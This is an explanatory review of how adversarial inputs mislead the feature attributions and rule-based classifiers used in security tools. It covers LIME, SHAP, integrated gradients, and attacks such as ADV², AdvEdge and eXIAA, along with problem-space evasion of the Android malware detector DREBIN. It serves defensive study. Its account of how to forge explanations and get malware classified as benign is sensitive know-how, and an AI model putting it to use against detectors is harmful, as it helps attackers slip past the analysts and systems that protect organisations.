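# How adversarial inputs mislead the explanations and rule-based classifiers of security AI

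## What do explanation methods and rule-based classifiers do in security, and where can they be attacked?

Security teams use machine-learning classifiers to detect malware, network intrusions and phishing emails. Many of these classifiers are too complicated for a person to follow, so teams pair them with an explanation method, which gives reasons for a verdict, usually by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. These scores are called attributions. Other teams use rule-based classifiers, which apply explicit conditions that a person wrote or an algorithm learned from data.

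Attackers try to make both explanation methods and rule-based classifiers fail. An adversarial input is a file, message or stream of traffic deliberately altered to make an AI system give a wrong verdict, a wrong explanation, or both. Evasion, which means getting a malicious input classified as benign, is the oldest and most familiar form of attack, while attacks on explanations are newer.

### One alert, from packet to analyst

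A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computers and networks. Detection tools raise alerts, junior analysts triage them, and more senior analysts investigate those that look serious. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, or one in 10,000. At that rate, a classifier that caught every attack but wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless alerts would give the analyst about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. An explanation is supposed to help the analyst tell the real attack from the false alarms.

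Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, applied this process to real alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology. The alerts came from Suricata, an open-source tool that compares network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that people write by hand. Software grouped related alerts and turned each group into a list of numerical features, such as how often the signature fires per day, which ports were involved, and how closely the group resembled earlier ones. A neural network then labelled each group "important" or "irrelevant". It labelled 99.6% of 4,000 test cases correctly, but the researchers had balanced the two classes evenly, and the alerts an analyst sees on an ordinary day are far from balanced.

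Kalakoti and colleagues ran four explanation methods on one alert that the network rated important with near certainty, and the four produced different rankings. LIME emphasized how rarely the same signature had appeared in similar alerts. SHAP emphasized that feature too, along with the internal and external port numbers. Integrated gradients emphasized the signature's ID number and a flag marking the alert as an outlier. The university's analysts had separately named five features that they considered decisive. On average, 68% of those five reached the top ranks under DeepLIFT, a method that compares a network's activity with its activity on a reference input, compared with 53% under LIME, 47% under SHAP and 34% under integrated gradients. Kalakoti and colleagues interpreted these results as strong agreement with the experts, which seems generous for SHAP and integrated gradients, since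 both scored below 50%.

Finally, the analyst looks at the verdict and the ranking and either closes the alert or escalates it. There was no attack in Tallinn, so these disagreements are normal.

### How the scores come about

LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are all post-hoc methods: a separate procedure computes the explanation after the classifier has given its verdict.

LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed making many altered copies of an input, for instance an email with random words deleted, and recording the classifier's score for each copy. LIME then fits a simple linear model to those scores:

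$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the linear model, and $z'$ records which pieces of the original survive in the copy $z$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as copies get further from the original $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises models that use too many features. The weights inside $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. But a linear model may fit badly if the classifier behaves erratically near the input. LIME also depends on the classifier's answers to artificial copies. According to Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, LIME uses about 2,000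 of these copies by default, and many of them resemble nothing in the training data.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who cooperated to earn it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the features be the players and the classifier's score be the payout. Each feature receives its average marginal contribution, that is, the change in the score when the feature joins a set $S$ of other features, averaged over all the orders in which the features could join:

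$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

$F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected score given only the features in $S$. Suppose a detector for Android malware has two features, permission to send text messages and a connection to a web address. The score is 0.1 with neither, 0.5 with the permission alone, 0.2 with the connection alone and 0.9 with both. The permission raises the score by 0.4 if it is added first and by 0.7 if it is added second, so its attribution is the average, 0.55. The connection raises the score by 0.1 or 0.4, so its attribution is 0.25. The two attributions sum to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values sum to this difference and also meet two other reasonable conditions. An absent feature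 must get zero, and a feature's attribution must never fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before.

The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so for most models SHAP software approximates the attributions, often by assuming that features are independent. Malware features rarely are. An app that calls the text-messaging function will normally request the matching permission too, so treating the two as independent means scoring combinations of features that few real apps have. TreeSHAP is a faster version specialised for decision trees. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) cautions that SHAP and LIME attributions describe associations inside a fitted model and do not establish causation.

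Neural networks allow a more direct route. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how quickly the score changes when feature $i$ moves slightly, and a plain gradient method uses it as the attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show why this can go wrong with a one-variable network, $f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is zero and $x$ gets no credit for the rise. Their alternative, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input:

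$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the input gets full credit, $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The attributions always sum to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals, whereas LIME and the general form of SHAP need only its outputs. Gradient methods are also little use for decision trees, whose output changes in steps and has a gradient of zero nearly everywhere.

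Respectable explanation methods can disagree even when applied correctly. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ alone determines the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) ran nine explanation methods on system logs, malware and manipulated images, and found large differences in which features the methods ranked as relevant. In *Position*, a paper on malware detection, Li and Gadyatskaya (2024) report that most explanation methods in that field are unstable, so an analyst who queries the same sample several times may get different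 explanations. If explanations often look odd even when no one has tampered with them, an odd-looking explanation is weak evidence of tampering.

### Trees, ensembles and hand-written rules

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions about features. In a port scan, an intruder probes a machine for ways in, and Bhusal and colleagues list many short connections and few successful logins as the signs an analyst would expect. A tree might test whether a host opened more than 100 connections in a minute, then whether they lasted under a second on average, and label the traffic a scan if both answers are yes. These thresholds are invented for illustration. In practice, a learning algorithm picks the questions and thresholds from labelled data. The path through the chart is the reason for the verdict. Those comparisons are the entire computation, so the explanation doesn't have to approximate anything.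 Lundberg and Lee say that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

A hand-written detection rule works the same way, except that a human analyst chose the conditions. A Suricata signature, for example, fires when traffic matches its pattern, and anyone can read the rule to see why it fired.

Tree ensembles are built from rules, but they are hard to read. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, $F(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t(x)$, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Boosted trees such as XGBoost add their outputs instead, and each new tree corrects the errors left by the earlier ones. An analyst can read a single tree $h_t$, but an ensemble sends each input down hundreds of paths, too many to read. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) therefore class single trees and regular expressions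 (text-matching patterns) as transparent and random forests as black boxes. In practice, teams explain ensembles with TreeSHAP or LIME, so the explanations are only as good as those methods. Even single trees can lose their transparency. Nadeem and colleagues mention studies that replaced the feature names with integers, leaving trees whose branches a reader can follow without knowing what they test.

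A readable explanation does not guarantee a correct verdict. A scanner that slows down to 99 connections a minute gets past the decision tree's first test, and the path through the tree then accurately shows how it reached the wrong verdict. A post-hoc explanation can also misrepresent the reasons for a verdict, because it is produced by a separate procedure. An attacker can therefore target the verdict or the explanation.

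### What the attacker can change, and to what end

Noppel and Wressnegger's *SoK*, a 2024 survey of attacks on post-hoc explanations, distinguishes attacks that manipulate the input, the model, or the whole system. Researchers have most often studied input manipulation, in which the attacker alters the file or traffic and leaves the rest of the system alone. In model manipulation, the attacker changes the classifier's learned parameters or replaces the classifier outright. The changed model must still pass the buyer's tests, so the attacker has to keep its accuracy close to that of an unmanipulated model, or keep its verdicts the same on nearly all inputs. Manipulation of the whole system is the most powerful. An attacker who controls every component can take the verdict from one model and compute the explanation on a different, better-looking one, which leaves the verdicts unchanged but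 makes the explanations false.

Poisoned training data is harder to place in this scheme. Noppel and Wressnegger treat it as an indirect way of manipulating the model, while Noppel's later thesis lists it as a fourth place of attack.

A malware author or an intruder usually controls only the file and the traffic. Changing the model takes a vendor, a supplier of pre-trained models, or an insider who can overwrite the deployed one, and changing the explanation software takes similar access. An attack that requires a doctored model is therefore weak evidence of what an outsider can do to a SOC that trusts its suppliers.

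What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can control. Many experiments assume full knowledge of the classifier, which few outsiders have. But keeping the classifier secret offers little protection, because malware tuned against one model can also evade another, as *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) notes.

Noppel and Wressnegger also sort attacks by aim. Ordinary evasion changes the verdict and ignores the explanation. The other combinations take account of both:

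| Kind of attack | Verdict | Explanation | What it could look like in a SOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-preserving | Stays as it was | Changes | The alert still fires, but the ranking sends the analyst to the wrong features |
| Explanation-preserving | Changes | Still looks normal | Malware passes as benign and nothing in the ranking seems out of place |
| Dual | Changes | Changes | Malware passes as benign, with reasons of the attacker's choosing |

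Each is an optimisation problem with one term for the verdict and one for the explanation. Write $F$ for the classifier's verdict, $h$ for the explanation and $\tilde x$ for the altered input. An explanation-preserving attack that works through the input alone then solves

$$\min_{\tilde x}\ \mathrm{att}_F\bigl(F(\tilde x)\bigr)+d\bigl(h(x),h(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

The term $\mathrm{att}_F$ gets smaller as the verdict moves towards the one the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how far the explanation is from the original. A prediction-preserving attack does the reverse, penalising any change in the verdict and rewarding a change in the explanation. A dual attack rewards change in both. An attacker who wants to change the explanation may accept any explanation far from the original (an untargeted attack) or aim for a particular one (a targeted attack).

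An evader might also manipulate the explanation, because defenders sometimes use explanations to catch evasion. If a small patch of the input changes the classification, that patch will tend to receive a high attribution, which a careful analyst or an automated check may notice.

### From a list of numbers to a working program

The formulas above assume that the attacker edits $x$ directly. This is nearly true for images, where the features are pixels the attacker can change, but a malware author can change the features only by changing the program.

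Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $x=\varphi(z)$. Their example is DREBIN, a detector that represents an Android app as a long row of ones and zeros, which record whether the app contains particular permissions, web addresses, screens and other components. An attacker can use a routine calculation to find which zeros to flip to ones, a change written as $\delta$. Reversing the mapping is harder because no general procedure turns $x+\delta$ into an app.

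Suppose the calculation selects a certain screen to add, one that is common in harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues' method finds a harmless app with that screen and copies the code that opens it, the code that implements it, and the statements that prepare its inputs. The copied code can add other features, called side-effect features, $\eta$. The detector then receives $x+\delta+\eta$, and the attacker usually cannot predict whether $\eta$ will help or hurt.

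The altered app must also meet conditions that have no counterpart in the feature space. It has to keep its malicious function, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of unused code. The attacker is also limited to the available kinds of change, which in this method meant only adding code. The size of the change matters much less here than in image research, where researchers keep changes small so that people won't notice them.

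Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding constraints. The converse holds if the attacker has transformations that can set any feature to any permitted value, but not in general. An experiment that edits only feature values therefore shows only that a real attack might be possible. Real attacks can still be practical. Given full knowledge of DREBIN, their method automatically generated evasive apps in a matter of minutes each.

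The gap is probably a bigger obstacle for attacks on explanations than for plain evasion. An attacker who only wants to evade detection can keep adding harmless code until the total score falls on the benign side. But to produce a particular ranking of features, the attacker has to get every large attribution right, and each side-effect feature may receive an attribution too.

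## How can a single altered input mislead the explanation?

In each attack below, the attacker changes only the input and leaves the classifier and the explanation software as the defender installed them. Researchers developed nearly all of these attacks on photographs, partly because photographs have no side-effect features. Results on photographs don't establish whether the same attacks work on malware or network traffic. The explanation of a photograph is usually a heatmap, which shows each pixel's attribution as a colour.

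### Moving the explanation and keeping the verdict

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, introduced the prediction-preserving attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\bigl(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon,\quad F(x+\delta)=F(x)$$

As before, $h$ is the explanation and $F$ is the verdict. $D$ measures how much the explanation has changed, and $\varepsilon$ limits the change to any one pixel. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of $D$. The first increases when the pixels that originally ranked highest lose attribution, the second when the heatmap's centre of mass moves, and the third when attribution concentrates in a region the attacker chooses. In each of 300 steps, the attack changes every pixel slightly in the direction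 that increases $D$. It keeps the result with the highest $D$ that still gets the original verdict. With the third version, a photograph of a trailer truck kept its correct label while the heatmap highlighted a cloud above the truck.

They tested the first two versions on 512 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacked plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. No label changed, and the classifier's confidence hardly moved. Both versions disrupted the heatmaps far more than random noise did, but noise alone could also change the heatmaps substantially, without any attacker. With $\varepsilon=8$, it left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels in the top 1,000.

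In these tests the attacker wanted the explanation to end up somewhere else and mostly didn't mind where. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also dictate the entire heatmap. Given a target explanation $h^t$, their attack minimises

$$\|h(\tilde x)-h^{t}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(\tilde x)-f(x)\|^2$$

The first term shrinks as the explanation approaches the target. The second penalises any change in the probability the classifier gives to any class, not only the winning one. The weight $\gamma$ balances the two. The attack starts from the original image and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that reduces the sum. In one demonstration, the final heatmap displayed a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

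To reduce the first term, the attacker has to know how the explanation responds to a change in the input. If the explanation is itself a gradient, that response is a second derivative. Most image networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0,z)$ and therefore have a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which way to change the input. During the search, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with softplus, $\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z})$, a smooth approximation that gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ grows. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

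The attack was tested on 100 images for each of six explanation methods, including integrated gradients. Each run used two randomly chosen photographs, one to supply the target heatmap and the other to be altered. The network assigned every altered image the same label as before, with a median change in output of about 0.001, and the forged heatmaps closely resembled their targets by three similarity measures. The attack also worked on three other network designs.

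### Why a small change is enough

Suppose a classifier has two features and its score is $f(x)=x_1+0.01\sin(100x_2)$. The gradient is $(1,\ \cos(100x_2))$. At $x_2=0$ it equals $(1,1)$, so a gradient explanation rates the two features as equally important. At $x_2=0.0157$ it equals $(1,0)$, so the explanation gives the second feature no importance, though the score has risen by only 0.01. An attacker can cancel that rise by lowering $x_1$ by 0.01. If the attacker instead leaves $x_1$ unchanged and raises $x_2$ to 0.0314, the score returns to its original value but the gradient becomes $(1,-1)$, so the second feature appears to count against the verdict.

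The ripple in this function is only 0.01 high, but its slope reaches 1, and the slope changes at a rate of up to 100. In general, a ripple of height $A$ and frequency $\omega$ has slopes up to $A\omega$, which change at rates up to $A\omega^2$. A very shallow ripple can therefore greatly change the function's slope, which a gradient explanation depends on, while barely changing its height, which the verdict depends on.

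Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the explanation method is working correctly. The gradient differs between the two inputs because the network responds differently around each one, but it is correct at both, so an audit of the explanation software would find nothing wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the effect geometrically. All inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who slides along the surface keeps the verdict. If the surface bends sharply, even a short slide swings the perpendicular direction a long way round. For networks with softplus units, they proved a limit on the swing:

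$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\|\ \le\ |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0)\ \le\ \beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two nearby inputs on the surface, and $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1. The distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between $p$ and $p_0$, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the maximum curvature in the neighbourhood, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. In the two-feature example, the surface is a wavy line with a maximum curvature of 100. The path from $x_2=0$ to $x_2=0.0157$ is about 0.019 long, so by the first inequality, $h$ can change by at most 1.9. It changes by about 0.77.

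The limit on the right grows with $\beta$ and stops limiting anything as softplus turns into ReLU, which is why smoothing the explanation is a candidate defence. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the prediction is therefore piecewise linear but the attribution is piecewise constant. When an input crosses a crease, its explanation changes abruptly even though its score barely changes.

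The number of features matters as well. To a first approximation, a small change $\delta$ alters the gradient by $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. A purely linear model has $H=0$, and nobody can shift its gradient. The simplest vulnerable model passes one weighted sum through a curve, $f(x)=q(w^\top x)$. Ghorbani and colleagues show that every attribution in this model then changes by the same proportion:

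$$\frac{w^\top\delta\;q''(w^\top x)}{q'(w^\top x)}$$

If the attacker moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w^\top\delta$ becomes $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Even if the length of the weight vector stays fixed, this sum can grow as features are added, so many invisible changes can have a large combined effect. This fits the experiments, in which the attacks worked less well on the small CIFAR-10 images than on the larger ImageNet photographs.

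In a model this simple, the input change that disturbs the explanation most also moves the score most, so an attacker cannot disturb the explanation without moving the score. Deeper networks don't have this constraint. Ghorbani and colleagues compared the directions of the two changes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that they can be at right angles, which lets an attacker disturb the explanation while holding the score steady.

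The curvature argument applies most directly to inputs that can change by small amounts, and many security features cannot. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, each of which can change slightly. A network intrusion detector may have only a few dozen features. DREBIN has very many features, but each is a one or a zero, so an attacker cannot raise a zero by 0.0157.

The example also applies most directly to plain gradients. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients would give the second feature an attribution of $0.01\sin(100x_2)$, which never exceeds 0.01, because the ripple's upward and downward slopes cancel along the path. This helps explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found integrated gradients the hardest of their three methods to attack. Dombrowski and colleagues showed that the method can still be manipulated. Unlike the two features in the example,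 pixels interact in a network, so an attacker can move attribution from one pixel to another without changing the total.

### Changing the verdict and forging the explanation

An intruder usually wants to change the verdict without producing an odd heatmap that reveals the attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) notes that an attack that preserves the explanation could hide the manipulation of the input.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, built such an attack and called it ADV². The attacker picks a class $c$ and a target heatmap $h^t$, and solves

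$$\min_{\tilde x}\ -\log f_c(\tilde x)+\lambda\,\|h(\tilde x)-h^{t}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_i|\tilde x_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as the probability of the chosen class rises, the second falls as the heatmap approaches the target, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The target in the main experiments was the heatmap of the unaltered photograph, so the predicted class changed while the explanation stayed normal. The same formula gives a dual attack with any other target.

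The search begins with ordinary evasion, for example 400 steps that use only the first term, because it was quicker to reach the wrong class first and then repair the heatmap. After that, both terms guide each step. Whenever a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$, the attack brings it back within that limit. The attacker needs complete access to the classifier and the explanation method.

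Zhang and colleagues attacked one explanation method from each of four families:

- Grad is the plain gradient, and it presents the same problem of vanishing second derivatives. They again substituted a smooth function for ReLU.
- CAM (class activation mapping) takes the patterns that the network's last convolutional layer detects, weights each by its importance for the class, and projects the result onto the image. The basic search works on it unaided.
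- RTS trains a second neural network to draw the heatmap in one pass. The attack needs an extra term that steers the part of this second network that encodes the image.
- MASK searches each image for a small region whose replacement with noise makes the probability of the class collapse. Because every heatmap is the product of its own search, the attack alternates between updating an estimate of the heatmap and adjusting the image, looking one step ahead.

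The tests used 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, and assigned each photograph a random wrong class. ADV² made the network choose that class in 96% to 100% of cases, with an average confidence of at least 0.98. Ordinary evasion succeeded every time, so forging the explanation as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. Distance is the average difference per pixel between the heatmaps of the altered and original photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

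| Explanation method | ADV² success rate | Heatmap distance, ordinary evasion | Heatmap distance, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

A second measure, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area that two heatmaps both highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. ADV² averaged above 0.5 for every method and above 0.9 for RTS. Zhang and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a plausible forgery, following a threshold used in object detection. That threshold is lenient, because two heatmaps that highlight equally large areas have an IoU of 0.5 when a third of each area has no match in the other.

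The attack also worked on a competition-winning medical model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. The IoU exceeded 0.62 for all four explanation methods.

### Why one image can satisfy both demands

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that such images exist because the explanation describes only part of what the classifier does, which lets an attacker control the verdict and the explanation separately. If an explanation reflected all the reasons for a verdict, a new verdict ought to bring a new explanation.

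To test this, Zhang and colleagues drew a random class and a random rectangle or circle for each photograph, then tried to alter the photograph so that it would get that class and a heatmap of that shape. The classifier assigned the chosen class in 99% to 100% of cases. With CAM, the forged heatmaps were on average 0.04 away from the random shape and 0.50 away from the original heatmap. The result was weakest with Grad, where the distances were 0.10 and 0.16. They also made photographs get one class and the heatmap of another, with a success rate of 100%.

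One suggested explanation for the gap is that each method uses only one aspect of the network. Grad uses slopes, CAM uses an internal layer, and MASK uses the relation between inputs and outputs. An attacker would then only have to make the altered image look normal in that respect. If this is right, a forgery made for one method should look wrong under another, and most did. Forgeries made for Grad had a distance of 0.24 under CAM, slightly worse than the 0.22 for ordinary evasion, which doesn't try to forge the explanation. Forgeries made for MASK had a distance of 0.74 under RTS. Those made for CAM carried over to some extent, with a distance of 0.13 under RTS, compared with 0.22 for ordinary evasion.

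The attacker needs to know which explanation method the defender uses, and a defender who runs several methods might catch the forgery when their explanations disagree. But when Kalakoti and colleagues ran four methods on a single alert, the methods disagreed without any attack, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of a forgery.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) lists both the curvature account and the gap account. The two seem compatible, and which one matters more probably depends on the explanation method. Plain gradients describe the network's slope correctly, and curvature is enough to make them change sharply. RTS doesn't use the classifier once its own network has been trained, so the gap is between two separate networks, and the attacker fools both with one image. The paper treats it as an open question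 whether the gap account holds for models that learn to classify and explain together.

Someone who sees a photograph of a dog labelled "cat" will know that the label is wrong, however reasonable the heatmap looks, which limits what explanation-preserving attacks can achieve on everyday photographs. A security analyst can't recognise malware by glancing at the file, so a forged explanation could matter more in security, if an attacker can produce one.

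For integrated gradients, Zhang and colleagues proved that the two demands pull against each other. The attributions must sum to the difference between the score and the baseline score, so a change in the score has to appear somewhere in the attributions:

$$f(\tilde x)-f(x)\ \le\ \sum_i\bigl|h_i(\tilde x)-h_i(x)\bigr|$$

An attack that moves the score by 0.8 must therefore change the attributions by at least 0.8 in total. The same holds for Shapley values if the reference point stays fixed. On a photograph, this constraint barely helps the defender, because 0.8 spread over 150,000 values is invisible. Over twenty features, the change averages at least 0.04 each, which an analyst might notice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint may be too loose to stop an attack. *EnsembleSHAP* notes that theoretical work on robust attributions has largely dealt with attacks that preserve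 the prediction, so there is little other theory on attacks that change it.

### Less visible changes

ADV² can alter any pixel. AdvEdge, an attack introduced in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2022), keeps ADV²'s joint loss but concentrates the changes along the edges of objects, where people are less likely to notice them than in a smooth area such as a clear sky. It uses a standard filter to score how sharply the image changes at each pixel, and multiplies every step of the search by that score. A variant, AdvEdge+, alters only the pixels whose edge score passes a threshold.

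*Hardening Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023), a longer study by the same team, covers four networks and adds two collections of smaller images. Both variants changed the verdict every time when they used ADV²'s search procedure, and they needed less noise than ADV². They needed more noise than ADV² when the search procedure shifted pixels sideways instead of changing their values.

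The 2022 paper also reports "significantly better" transfer between explanation methods, but its figures show only small improvements. Forgeries made for Grad on ResNet-50 had a distance of 0.241 under CAM, compared with 0.246 for ADV², and the largest improvements between different methods were about 0.03. The attacks sometimes failed, typically when the original heatmap was scattered across the whole image or when the photograph was close to the boundary between two classes.

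The same paper includes a rerun of ADV². On ResNet-50, the attack changed the verdict every time, slightly better than the 98% to 100% in the original work. But the forged MASK heatmaps were further from the originals (a distance of 0.545, compared with the 0.09 that Zhang and colleagues reported), and the average confidence under MASK was lower (0.535 instead of 0.99). The rerun used 300 steps where the original allowed up to 1,000, drew on a newer set of photographs, and may have scaled the heatmaps differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the attack seems to change the verdict reliably, while the quality of the forged explanation seems to depend heavily on the settings.

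Hiding changes along image edges exploits a weakness of human eyesight and has no obvious counterpart in a program or a stream of packets. The joint loss is more general because it requires only a score, an explanation and a way to change the input.

### Less access to the model

The attacks described so far rely on gradients, which an outsider rarely has for a detector inside someone else's network. Abdukhamidov and colleagues (2023) consider a weaker attacker who does not know the explanation method, but even this attacker has full access to the classifier.

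More recent work has looked for easier attacks. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attack CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. A CLIP heatmap can show how closely each patch of an image matches a word. Their attack, X-Shift, alters the image so that its patches match a word of the attacker's choice more closely, while an extra term in the attack's objective keeps the image as a whole matched to its original label. In one example, the label stayed "bench" while the heatmap shifted towards "ground". The attack does not change the model's parameters, but it uses the model's gradients, which anyone can compute if the weights are public.

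The labels' probabilities changed by at most 0.004 on average, so the verdicts were very stable. The heatmaps changed less than the paper's conclusions suggest. On ImageNet, the IoU between the top-ranked patches before and after the attack was 0.45 to 0.55, so roughly two thirds of those patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, it was 0.73 to 0.87. Seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset scored above 0.5, the level at which Zhang and colleagues would accept two heatmaps as a match. However, the two papers apply IoU to different kinds of heatmap.

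Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, dispense with gradients altogether. Their prediction-preserving attack, eXIAA, needs the classifier's predicted probabilities, the explanations, and a supply of other images. It works in a single pass:

1. Submit the original photograph, say of a dog, and note the class with the second-highest probability, say "cat".
2. From a stock of cat photographs, choose the one that the classifier labels "cat" with the most confidence.
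3. Request the explanation for that photograph and pick out the pixel values with the highest positive attributions.
4. Blend those values faintly into the same positions in the dog photograph.

The dog photograph now contains traces of the features that the classifier associates most strongly with cats. These traces are too weak to change the label but can be strong enough for the explanation to attribute importance to them. Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet photographs with three explanation methods and compared it with random noise. They measured the total change in the attributions as a percentage of the original total.

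How well the eXIAA attack works depends on the network. With DeepLIFT SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, a 3% blend of the top tenth of the positive features changed a vision transformer's explanations by 72%, compared with 32% for noise. Confidence in the original label moved by about one percentage point. On ResNet-18, an older design, the same settings changed the explanations by 38%, compared with 35% for noise. When Pesce and colleagues blended in only the top hundredth of the features, noise changed the explanations more than the attack did. Their claim that eXIAA significantly outperforms noise is fair for the transformer but hard to defend for ResNet-18.

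With eXIAA, the attacker also cannot choose what the altered explanation will show, so the attack could confuse an analyst but could not reliably direct the analyst to a chosen feature. The attack needs no access to the model's internals, but it does need the explanation of an image that the attacker supplies. A public service that returns reasons with its verdicts would provide that, but a SOC normally shows its explanations only to its own staff.

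## Do these attacks work on malware, network traffic and phishing data?

An attacker can change each pixel of a photograph slightly and independently of the others. Security data should be harder to attack because many of its features cannot change by tiny amounts, many depend on one another, and the altered file or traffic still has to work.

### Features that cannot move a little

An early assessment, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), compared six explanation methods on four neural networks: two that detect Android malware, one that detects malicious PDF files, and one that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. One criterion was robustness, meaning that adversarial changes to the input cannot decouple the explanation from the network's prediction.

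They measured the other criteria but judged robustness from the existing literature, without running any attacks. They concluded that none of the six methods was robust, but added that the known attacks required access to parts of the victim's system and needed further work before they would apply to security data. One obstacle was that a yes-or-no feature can only switch between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by a smaller amount. Two of the networks read program instructions or source code directly, and an image-style attack on them would probably produce broken code.

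Dependence between features is another obstacle to these attacks. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that network traffic records must obey. A maximum cannot be smaller than the corresponding mean, a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum, and TCP-only flags must be zero for any other protocol. An attack that changes each feature separately will break such rules and produce records that real traffic could not. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), all but one of the existing attacks on tabular data (data with one column per feature) ignored dependencies between features.

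### How much explanations vary without an attacker

Malware explanations often vary with no attacker involved, and an attack has to be judged against that baseline.

Warnecke and colleagues ran each explanation method several times on the same inputs and compared the top-ranked features. Plain gradients and integrated gradients gave identical results every time. On one Android detector, LIME repeated 48% of its top features from run to run, and SHAP repeated 26%. On the other Android detector, which reads an app's raw instructions, LIME repeated 4% and SHAP less than 1%.

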